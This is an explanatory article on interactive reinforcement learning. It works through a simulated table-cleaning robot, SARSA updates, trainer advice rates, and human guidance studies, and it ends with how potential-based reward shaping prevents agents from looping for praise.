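# Why interactive reinforcement learning is not supervised learning: how little a trainer should do and what counts as guidance

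## How an agent learns from reward and how a trainer can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task by trial and error. When the agent acts, the situation changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Nobody shows the agent a solution. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Interactive reinforcement learning adds a trainer, either a person or another program that already knows the task, who follows the agent's attempts and sometimes advises it. The trainer is there to speed up learning, because an agent learning alone can need far more attempts than are practical on a real robot.

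Researchers often shorten interactive reinforcement learning to IRL, but in much of machine learning IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning. That is a different technique, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Cruz, Magg and colleagues use IRL to mean interactive reinforcement learning in *Training Agents With Interactive Reinforcement Learning and Contextual Affordances* (2016) and in their later papers.

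### A robot that cleans a table

A small simulated task from the same 2016 paper makes a good running example. A robot with one usable arm stands in front of a table with a left side and a right side. Its hand starts at a third location, called home, where the sponge belongs. The robot has to wipe both sides of the table, but a cup stands on one of them. It can't wipe the side where the cup is, so it has to carry the cup across. With only one hand, it has to put the sponge away first.

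A state describes the situation at one moment, completely enough that the agent needs no memory of how it got there. In this task, a state consists of four facts: what the hand holds, where the hand is, where the cup is, and which sides are clean. An action is a move the agent can make. Cruz (2017), in *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, lists seven actions, counting the three movements separately, and calls the cup a goblet.

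| Action | Effect | When it ruins the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Get | The hand picks up the object at its location | The hand already holds the other object |
| Drop | The hand puts down what it holds | The robot drops the cup at home, or the sponge anywhere else |
| Go left, go right, go home | The hand moves, along with anything in it | Never |
| Clean | The sponge wipes the side under the hand | The hand is at home, or at the cup's location |
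| Abort | Everything returns to the start | Never |

The environment reward is the number the task itself returns after an action. Here it is 1 for finishing, −1 for reaching a failed state (one from which the robot can no longer finish, for example because it has lost the sponge) and −0.01 for every other step. The small penalty is meant to discourage detours. An episode is one attempt, from the start to success or failure.

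With the cup on the left, the shortest solution takes 15 actions: get the sponge, go right, clean, go home, drop the sponge, go left, get the cup, go right, drop the cup, go home, get the sponge, go left, clean, go home, drop the sponge. The first 14 actions earn −0.01 each and the last earns 1, for a total of 0.86, the most reward an episode can yield. The robot can also move the cup before cleaning anything, but it then has to carry the cup back later. Under the rules in the table, that route takes at least 20 actions and yields at most 0.81. It still counts as success, so an agent can learn to keep using it.

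The task has two versions with the same rewards. The version in the 2016 paper has 46 regular states, meaning states from which the robot can still finish. The version in the dissertation and in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) has 53.

This toy task is surprisingly hard for an agent to learn on its own. When Cruz and colleagues ran 100 untutored agents in 2016, none finished the task in the first 400 episodes, and the success rate eventually reached only 35 per cent. Most sequences of actions smash or lose something long before the fifteenth step, and the only positive reward comes at the end.

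### What the agent stores and how it changes

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The methods in these papers improve the policy indirectly, by learning to estimate how good each action is. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For a task this small, the estimates fit in a table with one number for each pair of state and action. In the cleaning experiments, they start as random numbers between 0 and 1, so at first they contain no information about the task.

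Later rewards count for less in the total future reward. A reward that arrives k steps after the next one is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Cruz and colleagues set γ to 0.9. For a robot about to take the first of the 15 actions, the final reward of 1 is therefore worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, and the step penalties along the way reduce the total to about 0.15. For a robot holding the sponge over its home position with both sides clean, dropping the sponge is worth the full 1. The values rise along the correct path, so an agent that always moves to the state with the highest value will reach the end.

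Always choosing the action with the highest value only works once the values are roughly right, and the agent can't get them right without trying actions that currently look bad. The usual compromise is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. The cleaning robot uses ε = 0.1. Random actions can still cause failures after the agent has learned, because only about one in five 15-action episodes has no random draw (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), and in this task one unlucky draw can end the attempt.

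The method that corrects the values is SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action, the five things that go into each correction. After taking action a in state s, the agent receives reward r, finds itself in state s′ and chooses its next action a′. It then applies this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets form a new estimate from the reward just received and the value of what comes next. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error. The learning rate α, which is 0.3 in the cleaning task, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update.

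Suppose the robot is holding the sponge over the left side, both sides are clean, and it goes home. Its old value for that move is 0.40. The move earns a reward of −0.01, and at home the robot chooses to drop the sponge, an action it currently values at 0.70. (All three values are invented for the example.) The fresh estimate is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.62. The error is 0.22, three tenths of that is 0.066, and the new value of going home is 0.466. The robot then drops the sponge and finishes. Because no further action follows, the fresh estimate is the reward of 1, and the value of dropping rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The next time the robot goes home from the same state, the update will use 0.79 instead of 0.70. The final reward thus spreads to the values of earlier actions one step per visit, which is a large part of why learning takes so long.

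Now suppose the epsilon-greedy rule had made the robot wander left again, an action it values at 0.20. SARSA uses the value of the action the robot chose, so the fresh estimate is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.17, and the value of going home falls to 0.331. Going home is no worse a choice than before, but SARSA lowers its value because the robot's next action was poor.

Q-learning, the other standard method, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest value available in s′, whatever the agent does next, so the value of going home would become 0.466 in both cases. SARSA learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its random actions, while Q-learning learns the value of the best behaviour. Cruz recounts a well-known comparison on a grid with a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1 and falling off gives −100. The SARSA agent learned a longer path that kept away from the edge, while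 the Q-learning agent learned the shorter, riskier one.

### Being told the answer and being given a score

In supervised learning, someone collects examples that each pair a situation with a label, the correct response. An algorithm then adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, in the hope that it will also respond correctly to new situations. A supervised version of the cleaning robot would need a list of states with the correct action for each. For example, if the hand is at home holding the sponge, the cup is on the left and both sides are dirty, the correct action is to go right.

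The standard textbook account explains the difference by the kind of signal the learner gets. An instructive signal names the right action, regardless of what the learner did. An evaluative signal scores the action the learner took and carries no information about the others. The cleaning robot's reward shows how little information an evaluative signal can carry. In the state just described, going right is correct and going left wastes time, yet both moves return −0.01. A label would identify the correct move immediately, but with only the score, the robot has to try both moves more than once and wait for the consequences to propagate back through the values.

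A learner that receives scores has to explore, because it must find good actions before it can prefer them. Pure supervised learning has no exploration problem, since a learner that receives labels has no reason to try a wrong answer to see what happens.

A trainer who tells the robot "go right" adds an instructive signal to a process that otherwise relies on scores. Cruz and colleagues want the trainer to step in as little as possible because, they argue, frequent advice would turn the whole process into supervised learning.

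### Two places for a trainer

A trainer can intervene at two obvious points in the reinforcement learning loop. The first is when the agent chooses an action, which the trainer may replace with another before the agent carries it out. Cruz and colleagues call this policy shaping. The second is after the agent has acted, when the trainer may add to the environment's reward or replace it, which is called reward shaping. If the trainer does nothing, the agent's chosen action or the environment's reward stands.

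Replacing the agent's action affects the arithmetic differently. When the robot has come home with the sponge and is about to move left, the trainer can substitute "drop". The update for the previous move then uses the value of dropping, which gives 0.466 instead of 0.331. The robot drops the sponge and receives a reward of 1 from the task, so the trainer has changed what the agent experiences without changing how it is rewarded. Because SARSA values the behaviour actually followed, here it values the joint behaviour of agent and trainer.

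If the trainer instead rewards the move home with an extra 0.5, the fresh estimate (with dropping as the next action) becomes 1.12, and the value of going home rises to 0.616. The task alone can yield at most 0.89 from that state. The agent's estimate now combines the environment reward with the trainer's approval, and the agent can't tell them apart. Human reward is also awkward to use because people give it partly for what the agent did earlier and partly for what they would like it to do next. Cruz and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing policy shaping.

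Najar and Chetouani (2021), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, distinguish four things that advice can act on: the reward function, the stored values, the policy, and the rule that selects an action from them. This section simplifies these to two, the choice of action and the reward, which are enough for the cleaning robot.

### How often, how right, how closely followed

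Three probabilities describe the advice in these experiments. The advice rate L is the probability that the trainer advises at a given step. Consistency C is the probability that a piece of advice is right. Obedience O is the probability that the agent follows the advice it receives.

L and C come from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, where they had a slightly different job. There the trainer doesn't suggest actions. It labels an action "right" or "wrong" after the agent has taken it, L is the chance that such a label arrives, and C is the chance that the label agrees with the best policy. The agent also uses an estimate of C to decide how far to trust what it hears. If an action has collected Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the labels on other actions are left aside, the probability that it is a best action is

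C^Δ / ( C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ )

With C at 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8, and two give 0.94. With C at 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels the trainer gives, because they are no better than coin flips.

At each step, the cleaning robot of 2016 first chooses an action by its own epsilon-greedy rule. Then, with probability L, a trainer overrides that choice without any such weighing. The trainer is a program that has already learned the task by ordinary reinforcement learning. With probability C, it suggests the action with the highest value in its own table, and otherwise it suggests the one with the lowest. "Wrong" advice is therefore harsher than it sounds, because it is always the worst available suggestion, whereas a confused person might be wrong at random.

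The harm from bad advice depends on the version of the task. In the 2016 experiments with a trainer, a neural network ruled out every action that would lead to a failed state, for both the robot and the trainer. The "contextual affordances" in the paper's title are this knowledge of which actions are possible in which state. Bad advice could then waste time but could not end the episode. In 2019, Cruz and colleagues left the filter out, and bad advice could lead directly to a reward of −1, so results for the same L and C in the two papers are not directly comparable.

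The 2019 paper adds obedience (O) to mimic human learners, who don't always do as they are told. At O = 0 the agent ignores all advice and is an ordinary reinforcement learner. In the 2016 algorithm, the advised action replaces the agent's own, which amounts to O = 1.

If the three probabilities are independent, they multiply. With L = 0.25, C = 0.8 and O = 0.5, the trainer gives advice at a quarter of the steps. The agent follows good advice at 10 per cent of all steps and bad advice at 2.5 per cent, and chooses its own action at the remaining 87.5 per cent. In a 15-action episode, the trainer determines what the robot does at fewer than two steps on average.

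## The claim that frequent advice turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning

The claim takes up one sentence of the 2016 paper. In their scenario, which has one simulated robot, Cruz and colleagues want the rate of interaction with the trainer (the advice rate L) to be "as low as possible" because "with a high rate of interaction, RL [reinforcement learning] becomes supervised learning". They cite nothing in support and report no experiment on the point, and their next sentence is about whether the advice is right. A year later, Cruz repeats the sentence almost word for word in his dissertation, but applies it to any interactive reinforcement learning scenario.

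Two later papers co-written by Cruz give a milder version of the claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) warns that a learner with too much advice "never gets to know other alternatives", because the trainer takes most of the decisions. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2021) also warns that such a learner gets limited experience of exploring. Neither warning mentions supervised learning, and any agent that explores too little will miss alternatives, whether or not it learns from labels.

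Nguyen and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games* (Taylor, Carboni and colleagues, 2014) for their warning, but Taylor and colleagues give a narrower one. They think that too much advice could hinder a student that differs significantly from its teacher. Two of them, Torrey and Taylor, gave the same caveat earlier in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013). Their teachers and students may use different learning methods and different descriptions of the state. In the game Pac-Man, one description consists of 16 features that count objects at various distances, and another consists of 7 carefully engineered features. A teacher with one description may recommend different moves in two situations that are identical in the student's description, and the student cannot store both. The cleaning robot and its trainer have the same states and actions, so this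 reason for restraint doesn't apply to them. Torrey and Taylor limit advice mainly because they would like their methods to work for human students too, and people have limited patience and attention.

### The argument in steps

Cruz and colleagues don't spell out why frequent advice should have this effect. The most natural reconstruction goes like this:

1. At a high advice rate, the trainer picks most of the agent's actions.
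2. An agent that learns from actions someone else picked is learning from labels.
3. The agent therefore ends up with the trainer's policy, as a supervised learner would.

Whether the trainer picks most of the actions is a matter of arithmetic. In the 2016 algorithm, the robot always picks the first action of an episode itself, and each later action comes from the trainer with probability L. For the shortest successful episode, which has 15 actions, the averages are:

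| Advice rate L | Actions the trainer picks | Actions the robot picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |

The trainer accounts for the majority once L exceeds about 0.54. Cruz and colleagues tested rates from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2016, so they did not test the extreme case in the last row.

These counts overstate the trainer's influence because advice changes nothing when the robot would have chosen the same action anyway. For this reason, Torrey and Taylor would like teachers to save their advice for students' mistakes. As the robot improves, more of the advice matches its own choice.

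In another way, the counts understate the influence of advice. Advice overrides the robot's random actions as well as its deliberate ones, so after the first action the rate of random exploration falls from ε to ε(1 − L). With ε = 0.1 and L = 0.9, the robot acts randomly on 1 per cent of steps, or roughly once every seven episodes.

### The advice algorithm, line by line

The premise about labels depends on what the agent does with an action that the trainer picked. In words, the 2016 algorithm runs as follows:

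1. Before training, the robot fills its table of action values with random numbers.
2. At the start of an episode, it picks an action by the epsilon-greedy rule, leaving out actions that would lead to a failed state.
3. It carries out the action and observes the reward and the new state.
4. It picks its next action by the same rule.
5. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below L, the trainer's advice replaces the action from step 4.
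6. It updates the value of the action it carried out in step 3.
7. The new state becomes the current state, the next action becomes the current action, and the robot returns to step 3 unless the episode is over.

Advice, which is right with probability C, enters only at step 5. The update in step 6 is the ordinary SARSA rule, which moves the old value towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), where r is the environment reward. The next action a′ may come from the trainer, but the rule has no term for agreeing with the trainer and no record of who picked either action. If two robots start with the same table, and one follows advice while the other picks the same actions by luck, they finish with identical tables. Torrey and Taylor write that their learning algorithms, versions of SARSA and Q-learning, can treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration".

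A supervised update commonly reduces −log p(a\*|s), where a\* is the action the trainer named and p(a\*|s) is the probability the learner currently gives it in state s. Each update makes a\* more likely and, because the probabilities add up to one, makes the other actions less likely in total. It doesn't use the reward. SARSA, by contrast, changes one number in the table and leaves the values of the other actions in that state unchanged. Some methods combine reinforcement learning with a term for matching labels, but the cleaning robot's algorithm doesn't.

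Bad advice shows the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. Suppose a robot without the filter against failed states is holding the sponge over the side where the cup stands, and the trainer twice tells it to clean. If cleaning starts with a value of 0.5 and each attempt ends in failure and a reward of −1, the value falls first to 0.05 and then to −0.265. The robot becomes less likely to clean there, whereas a supervised learner given the same advice would become more likely to. The premise that learning from the trainer's choices means learning from labels is therefore false for this algorithm.

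The claim is also false for the larger system that Moreira and colleagues built, in which a simulated robot arm sorts objects by colour and shape and a neural network estimates the action values from images. Training starts with 1,000 actions that fill a memory. The first 900 are random and the trainer picks the last 100, so the advice rate is 100 per cent for those 100 steps. Each memory entry records a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but not whether the trainer chose the action. After every later action, the network trains on 128 entries drawn at random. At first, about 13 of these come from the trainer, and the network learns from their rewards exactly as it does from the rest.

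### Three meanings of "becomes supervised learning"

The claim that frequent advice turns reinforcement learning into supervised learning could be about who chooses the actions, the target of the update, or what limits the agent's final policy. How accurate it is depends on which of these is meant.

The claim is fair as a description of who chooses the actions. With L at 0.9, the trainer chooses most of them, so a high score during training may reflect the trainer's skill rather than the agent's. Nguyen and colleagues tested the extreme case on a standard problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. One of their simulated trainers was always right and advised at every step, nearly 100,000 steps over 500 episodes. The agents reached the top score within a few episodes, but, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the trainer had made every decision. The result therefore doesn't show whether the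 agents could balance the pole on their own. Cruz's dissertation also includes runs of the cleaning task with L and C both at 1, but he too measured the reward while the trainer was still advising.

The claim is wrong about the update's target, which is an estimate of future reward no matter who picked the action.

The claim that frequent advice limits the final policy is harder to answer. A supervised learner cannot find out that its labels are poor, because it receives nothing else. A reinforcement learner can in principle do as well as the task allows, provided it tries the right actions. Suppose the trainer always takes the longer route and moves the cup before any cleaning. If it advises at every step, the robot never cleans the free side first, so its table contains no evidence that this would be better. As long as the trainer stays, the robot earns at most 0.81 per episode instead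 of 0.86.

The robot does this because it lacks experience, the problem Moreira and colleagues warn about, although it looks like a student copying a mediocre teacher. Once the robot chooses for itself, it can still discover the shorter route because the environment still rewards that route more, which is a second source of information that a supervised learner doesn't have.

### Advice at every step, and always right

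If frequent advice turned reinforcement learning into supervised learning, the effect should be clearest at L = 1 and C = 1. None of these papers reports what an agent can do alone after such training, so the calculation below is this reference's own. It applies the 2016 algorithm and settings to a trainer that knows the 15-action solution.

Start with the actions on the trainer's path. If n actions remain, counting the current one, and the final state has a value of zero, the value of the current action settles at

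V(n) = 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.01 (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻²) = 1.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1

For the first of the 15 actions, this again gives about 0.15 (0.9¹⁴ minus about 0.077 in step penalties). With a learning rate of 0.3, getting close to that value takes roughly 80 episodes.

The robot never carries out the actions that the trainer never picks, so it never updates their random starting values, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three such actions in a state where the advised action is worth 0.15. The probability that all three are below 0.15 is 0.15³, so the probability that at least one is higher is 1 − 0.15³, which is over 99 per cent. Without the trainer, a robot that always takes the action with the highest value would almost certainly leave the trainer's path straight away.

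These numbers shift slightly because the robot picks the first action of each episode itself. Advice therefore starts with the second action, going right with the sponge, whose value settles near 0.18. The robot could also go left, stay at home or put the sponge back, and the chance that at least one of these has a higher value is about 99.4 per cent.

Picking up the sponge at the start is the only action this robot would learn to choose for itself. It tries the alternatives at that point, and the trainer then chooses the remaining actions in each episode. The robot learns that starting with a detour has a lower value.

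Further along the path, the advised actions have higher values, so the robot is less likely to stray:

| Action on the trainer's path | Settled value | Chance that at least one of three untried actions has a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 2: go right with the sponge | 0.18 | 99% |
| 5: drop the sponge at home | 0.28 | 98% |
| 8: carry the cup to the right | 0.43 | 92% |
| 11: get the sponge again | 0.62 | 76% |
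| 14: go home with the sponge | 0.89 | 30% |
| 15: drop the sponge | 1.00 | 0% |

In every state on the path, the agent has at least three alternatives that don't ruin the attempt. The chance that the advised action has the highest value at every step from the second action to the last is less than one in 100 trillion.

A supervised learner could learn to follow the path from a single episode of the same advice. The path never visits a state twice, so a table with one label per state would reproduce every advised action. The reinforcement learner still can't reproduce them all after 80 episodes of perfect advice, so the advice hasn't turned it into a supervised learner.

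The values the robot did learn also depend on the trainer. The 0.18 for going right is the value of going right and then having the trainer pick the next 13 actions, so it no longer applies once the trainer leaves. The first corrections after that may even raise the values of earlier actions before lowering them, because they use the value of the robot's own next choice, which will often be an inflated random number.

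Q-learning wouldn't avoid the problem. It updates an action's value using the highest value in the next state, and with advice at every step, this is often the random initial value of an action the agent hasn't tried. These random values would then affect the values of the advised actions while the trainer was still there.

A side experiment in the 2016 paper comes closest to a test. To imitate a trainer who gets tired, Cruz and colleagues multiplied L by 0.95 after every episode. As the advice thinned out, the robots took more actions per episode, which Cruz and colleagues attribute to exploring poor actions without guidance. After about 25 episodes, the robots used their own knowledge to bring the number down again. This result fits the calculation and shows that the damage isn't permanent. But it isn't a clean test, because the trainer never leaves altogether. A robot that starts at L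 = 0.9 still gets advice at a quarter of its steps after 25 episodes. A direct test would train robots at L = 1, remove the trainer, switch off learning and count how many finish the task.

### How much depends on the starting values

The calculation relies on the random starting values, and the experimenter chooses how to set them. Torrey and Taylor found that this choice matters a good deal when agents learn from advice. With optimistic starting values, which are higher than the true ones, an agent keeps trying unexplored actions and delays repeating the advised ones. An agent with pessimistic values doesn't do this and benefits much more from advice, so Torrey and Taylor used pessimistic values in their experiments.

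The random initial values in the cleaning robot's table are mostly too high at the start of the path, where even the best action is worth only 0.15. If the table started at zero instead, the robot would need enough advised episodes for the final reward to spread back along the path. Going right would then have a value of 0.18 and the alternatives would still have zero, so the robot would go right and then follow the trainer's path to the end.

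This robot would look much like a supervised learner. Its behavior still depends on the reward, because if the trainer's path led to a failed state, the values of the advised actions would end up below zero and the robot would try something else. But when the path works, the robot leaves it only through occasional random actions, and frequent advice removes most of those. Pessimistic starting values therefore make advice more useful, but they also bring the agent closest to the outcome Cruz and colleagues fear, in which it ends up near the trainer's policy and is slow to find a better one.

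### What survives of the claim

Cruz and colleagues' advice to keep the rate "as low as possible" doesn't follow from this. The update is the same at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.1, so there is no rate at which reinforcement learning becomes supervised learning. Also, the lowest possible rate is zero, which leaves the robot to learn alone, and the trainer is there because learning alone takes so long.

L does change how many choices the robot makes for itself, and on this point the worry is reasonable. At L = 0.9, in episodes of 15 actions, the robot makes about 1.4 choices per episode after the first action, or about 84 over 60 episodes. The path has 14 states after the first, each with at least three alternatives, so 84 choices allow about two tries for each alternative.

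Two tries are often too few. For example, going left with the sponge before going right is a detour with a true value of about 0.15. If its starting value is 0.75, the robot has to try it nine times before its value drops below 0.18, the value of going right, even if all the later values are already correct. A trainer that steps in almost every time prevents these mistakes, so the robot doesn't learn that they are mistakes.

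The claim therefore holds up only in the version from Moreira and colleagues, that a learner given frequent advice never gets to know the alternatives. This version supports a weaker rule than keeping advice rare throughout training. The robot needs to make enough of its own choices to correct its values, but it could make many of them after a period of heavy advice, as the robots with the tiring trainer did.

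## What counts as guidance

The cleaning robot's trainer can only name an action. Many other systems accept only rewards and punishments, on the assumption that people will use them to judge what the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) tested that assumption and found that many people use them differently.

### People use rewards to point ahead

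In the experiment, a virtual robot called Sophie had to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. The recipe was to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The task had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie learned it by Q-learning. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

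Eighteen people trained Sophie. They rated their experience with machine learning at an average of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and they earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone afterwards. They could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. In the instructions, the researchers described this as feedback and told participants that they couldn't tell Sophie what to do. Participants could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The algorithm treated these rewards like any others, but the researchers could see from the clicks what people were trying to communicate.

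If people had been judging past actions, their object rewards would have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for 8 of the 18 participants, fewer than half of these rewards were. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and an empty bowl or tray was on it. They argue that praise for an empty bowl on the shelf can only be a hint to use it next, and 15 of the 18 participants gave such rewards. The interface may have encouraged them, since clicking on an object is a natural way to point at it. But they did it despite the instructions, and in interviews many said they had meant to show Sophie what to use next.

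Sending a hint as a reward can teach the wrong thing. Suppose Sophie has just turned to the shelf and the trainer gives the bowl a reward of 1, meaning "pick this up". Q-learning credits the reward to the turn. With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3, the reward adds 0.3 to the value of turning to the shelf and nothing to the value of picking up the bowl.

About 70 per cent of all rewards were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because it had no visible effect.

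In a follow-up study, Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate channel for guidance. A trainer could point to an object, and Sophie would choose its next action from those involving that object. Trainers with both channels needed roughly 15 attempts to teach the task instead of 29, and Sophie took about 55 per cent fewer actions. Guidance gave Sophie extra information, but it also made the rewards cleaner, because people no longer had to use them as hints. The comparison doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

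### The forms advice takes

Guidance is advice that influences which action the agent tries next, whereas feedback judges an action it has already taken. Najar and Chetouani make the same distinction, but note that some researchers call all interactive training guidance, while others use the word only for narrowing the agent's choice to a few actions. The two call advice that names a single action a contextual instruction, which is what the cleaning robot receives.

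Their survey and the one by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents*, cover these main forms:

| Form | Example for the cleaning robot | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Wrong", after the robot went left | After the action |
| Correction | "You should have gone right" | After the action |
| Narrowed choice | "Go left or right" | Before the action |
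| Instruction | "Go right" | Before the action |
| Rule | "Never drop the sponge away from home" | Often before training |
| Demonstration | The trainer steers the robot through the whole task | Often before training |

Corrections are hard to class as either guidance or feedback. "You should have gone right" contains the same information as "go right", but it arrives too late for the current step, so the robot can use it only when it returns to the same state. Both surveys group corrections with judgements of past actions, so "feedback" includes messages that name the right action as well as messages that only score the one taken.

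Rules raise a different problem, because the advice rate L doesn't measure their influence. Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment in simulated robot football in which the defending players received two rules before training, to move closer to the ball if they were far from it and to do something with it if they were near. The trainer gave no further advice, but the rules applied throughout training, and the team did better than one without them. The cleaning robot of 2016 had similar help from its filter against failed states, which restricted its choices at every step, even when the trainer gave no advice. An experiment at L = 0.1 therefore involved much more outside knowledge than one hint in every ten steps.

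Najar and Chetouani don't count demonstrations as advice, because the trainer carries out the task instead of talking about it. In their view, a robot can ignore an instruction, but under remote control it has to do what the trainer does. They add that steering a robot with a joystick amounts to giving it a continuous stream of instructions. Conversely, the cleaning robot of 2016 always obeys, so at L = 1 the instructions it receives would amount to a demonstration of everything after the first action.

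### How much a single message can tell

Information theory gives a rough way to compare these forms. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent has n actions that all seem equally likely to be the best, naming the best one provides log₂ n bits. For the cleaning robot's seven actions, that is about 2.8 bits. Narrowing the choice to two actions provides 1.8 bits, and a "right" or "wrong" label provides at most 1.

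In practice a label usually provides less. A robot that picks one of seven actions at random will be told "wrong" six times out of seven, which rules out only one action each time. On average, the first label provides about 0.6 bits, and the robot needs nearly four labels to identify the best action. The advantage of an instruction shrinks as the robot improves. If the robot already assigns 90 per cent probability to the best action and divides the rest equally among the other six, an instruction provides 0.73 bits and a label for its favourite action provides 0.47.

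These figures assume that there is one best action and that the trainer is always right. If the trainer is right 80 per cent of the time, a label provides at most 0.28 bits. But labels require less of the trainer. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out that a person can often see that an agent has done badly without knowing why, and so cannot suggest a better action.

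### Turning labels into choices

Griffith and colleagues use labels on past actions to influence future ones. Their agent works out two probabilities for each action and multiplies them:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

The symbol ∝ means the agent scales the products to add up to 1. The first factor, π_R(a), is the probability that action a is best according to the agent's own experience of the environment reward. To estimate it, the agent stores a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single number. It draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action has the highest value.

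The second factor, π_F(a), comes from the trainer's labels. Δ again stands for an action's surplus of "right" labels over "wrong" ones. If each state has only one best action, then

π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Suppose the cleaning robot is choosing between left and right, and estimates from its own experience that left has a 60 per cent chance of being better. The trainer, whose labels are correct 80 per cent of the time, has labelled going right as correct once. Based on the label alone, right has a 0.8 probability of being better and left has 0.2. Multiplying the two probabilities for each direction gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for right and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for left, so the robot goes right with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73 per cent.

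The label changes the robot's choice but not its estimates of future reward. If the robot later becomes 99 per cent sure that left is better, the same label leaves only a 4 per cent chance of going right. Experience can therefore overrule a mistaken label, though many mistaken labels are harder to overrule. With C at 0.8, ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give odds of about a million to one in favour of an action. The formula treats the trainer's errors as independent, but Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, warn that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

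The term "policy shaping" covers both Griffith's method and the cleaning robot's, but they use advice differently. The cleaning robot's trainer overrides one choice, and the robot keeps no record of the advice. Najar and Chetouani call this decision biasing. Griffith's agent keeps the labels and uses them every time it returns to the state where they were given.

Griffith and colleagues compared their method, policy shaping, with reward shaping in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the agent learning alone and 1 is the best possible. When the trainer labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and reward shaping scored 0.54. In Frogger the scores were 0.45 and 0.11. When the trainer labelled half the steps and got 80 per cent of those labels right, policy shaping still led in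 Frogger, but the two methods were too close to separate in Pac-Man.

### How praise can change the goal

In the same experiments, agents with shaped rewards sometimes got stuck in loops when labels were rare or wrong, which is a more serious problem than slow learning. Pac-Man moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until a ghost came close. The agents stored the trainer's praise and kept adding it to later rewards, so they could keep collecting reward by repeating a loop.

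The cleaning robot can fall into the same trap. Suppose it is at home with the sponge and both sides of the table are clean. Dropping the sponge finishes the task and earns 1. The trainer, wanting to help, adds 0.5 every time the robot comes home from the left side. The robot can now go left, come home for the praise, and repeat. With the usual step penalty of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, one round trip is worth

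−0.01 + 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.431

Each later round trip is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before, so the total is 0.431 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.27. Finishing earns only 1, so the best policy under the combined reward is never to finish. Any praise above about 0.23 has this effect.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

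F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards an agent collects on its way through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as the potential is zero at the end of the task (or, if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded). This remainder depends only on where the agent starts, so every action in a state loses the same amount of value and the best action does not change.

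In the example, let home with the sponge have a potential of 0.5, and let the left side and the finished state have zero. Coming home now earns an extra 0.45, but going left again costs 0.5, and so does finishing:

| Choice at home with the sponge | Task reward only | Praise of 0.5 for coming home | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the sponge and finish | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Go back and forth forever | −0.10 | 2.27 | −0.60 |

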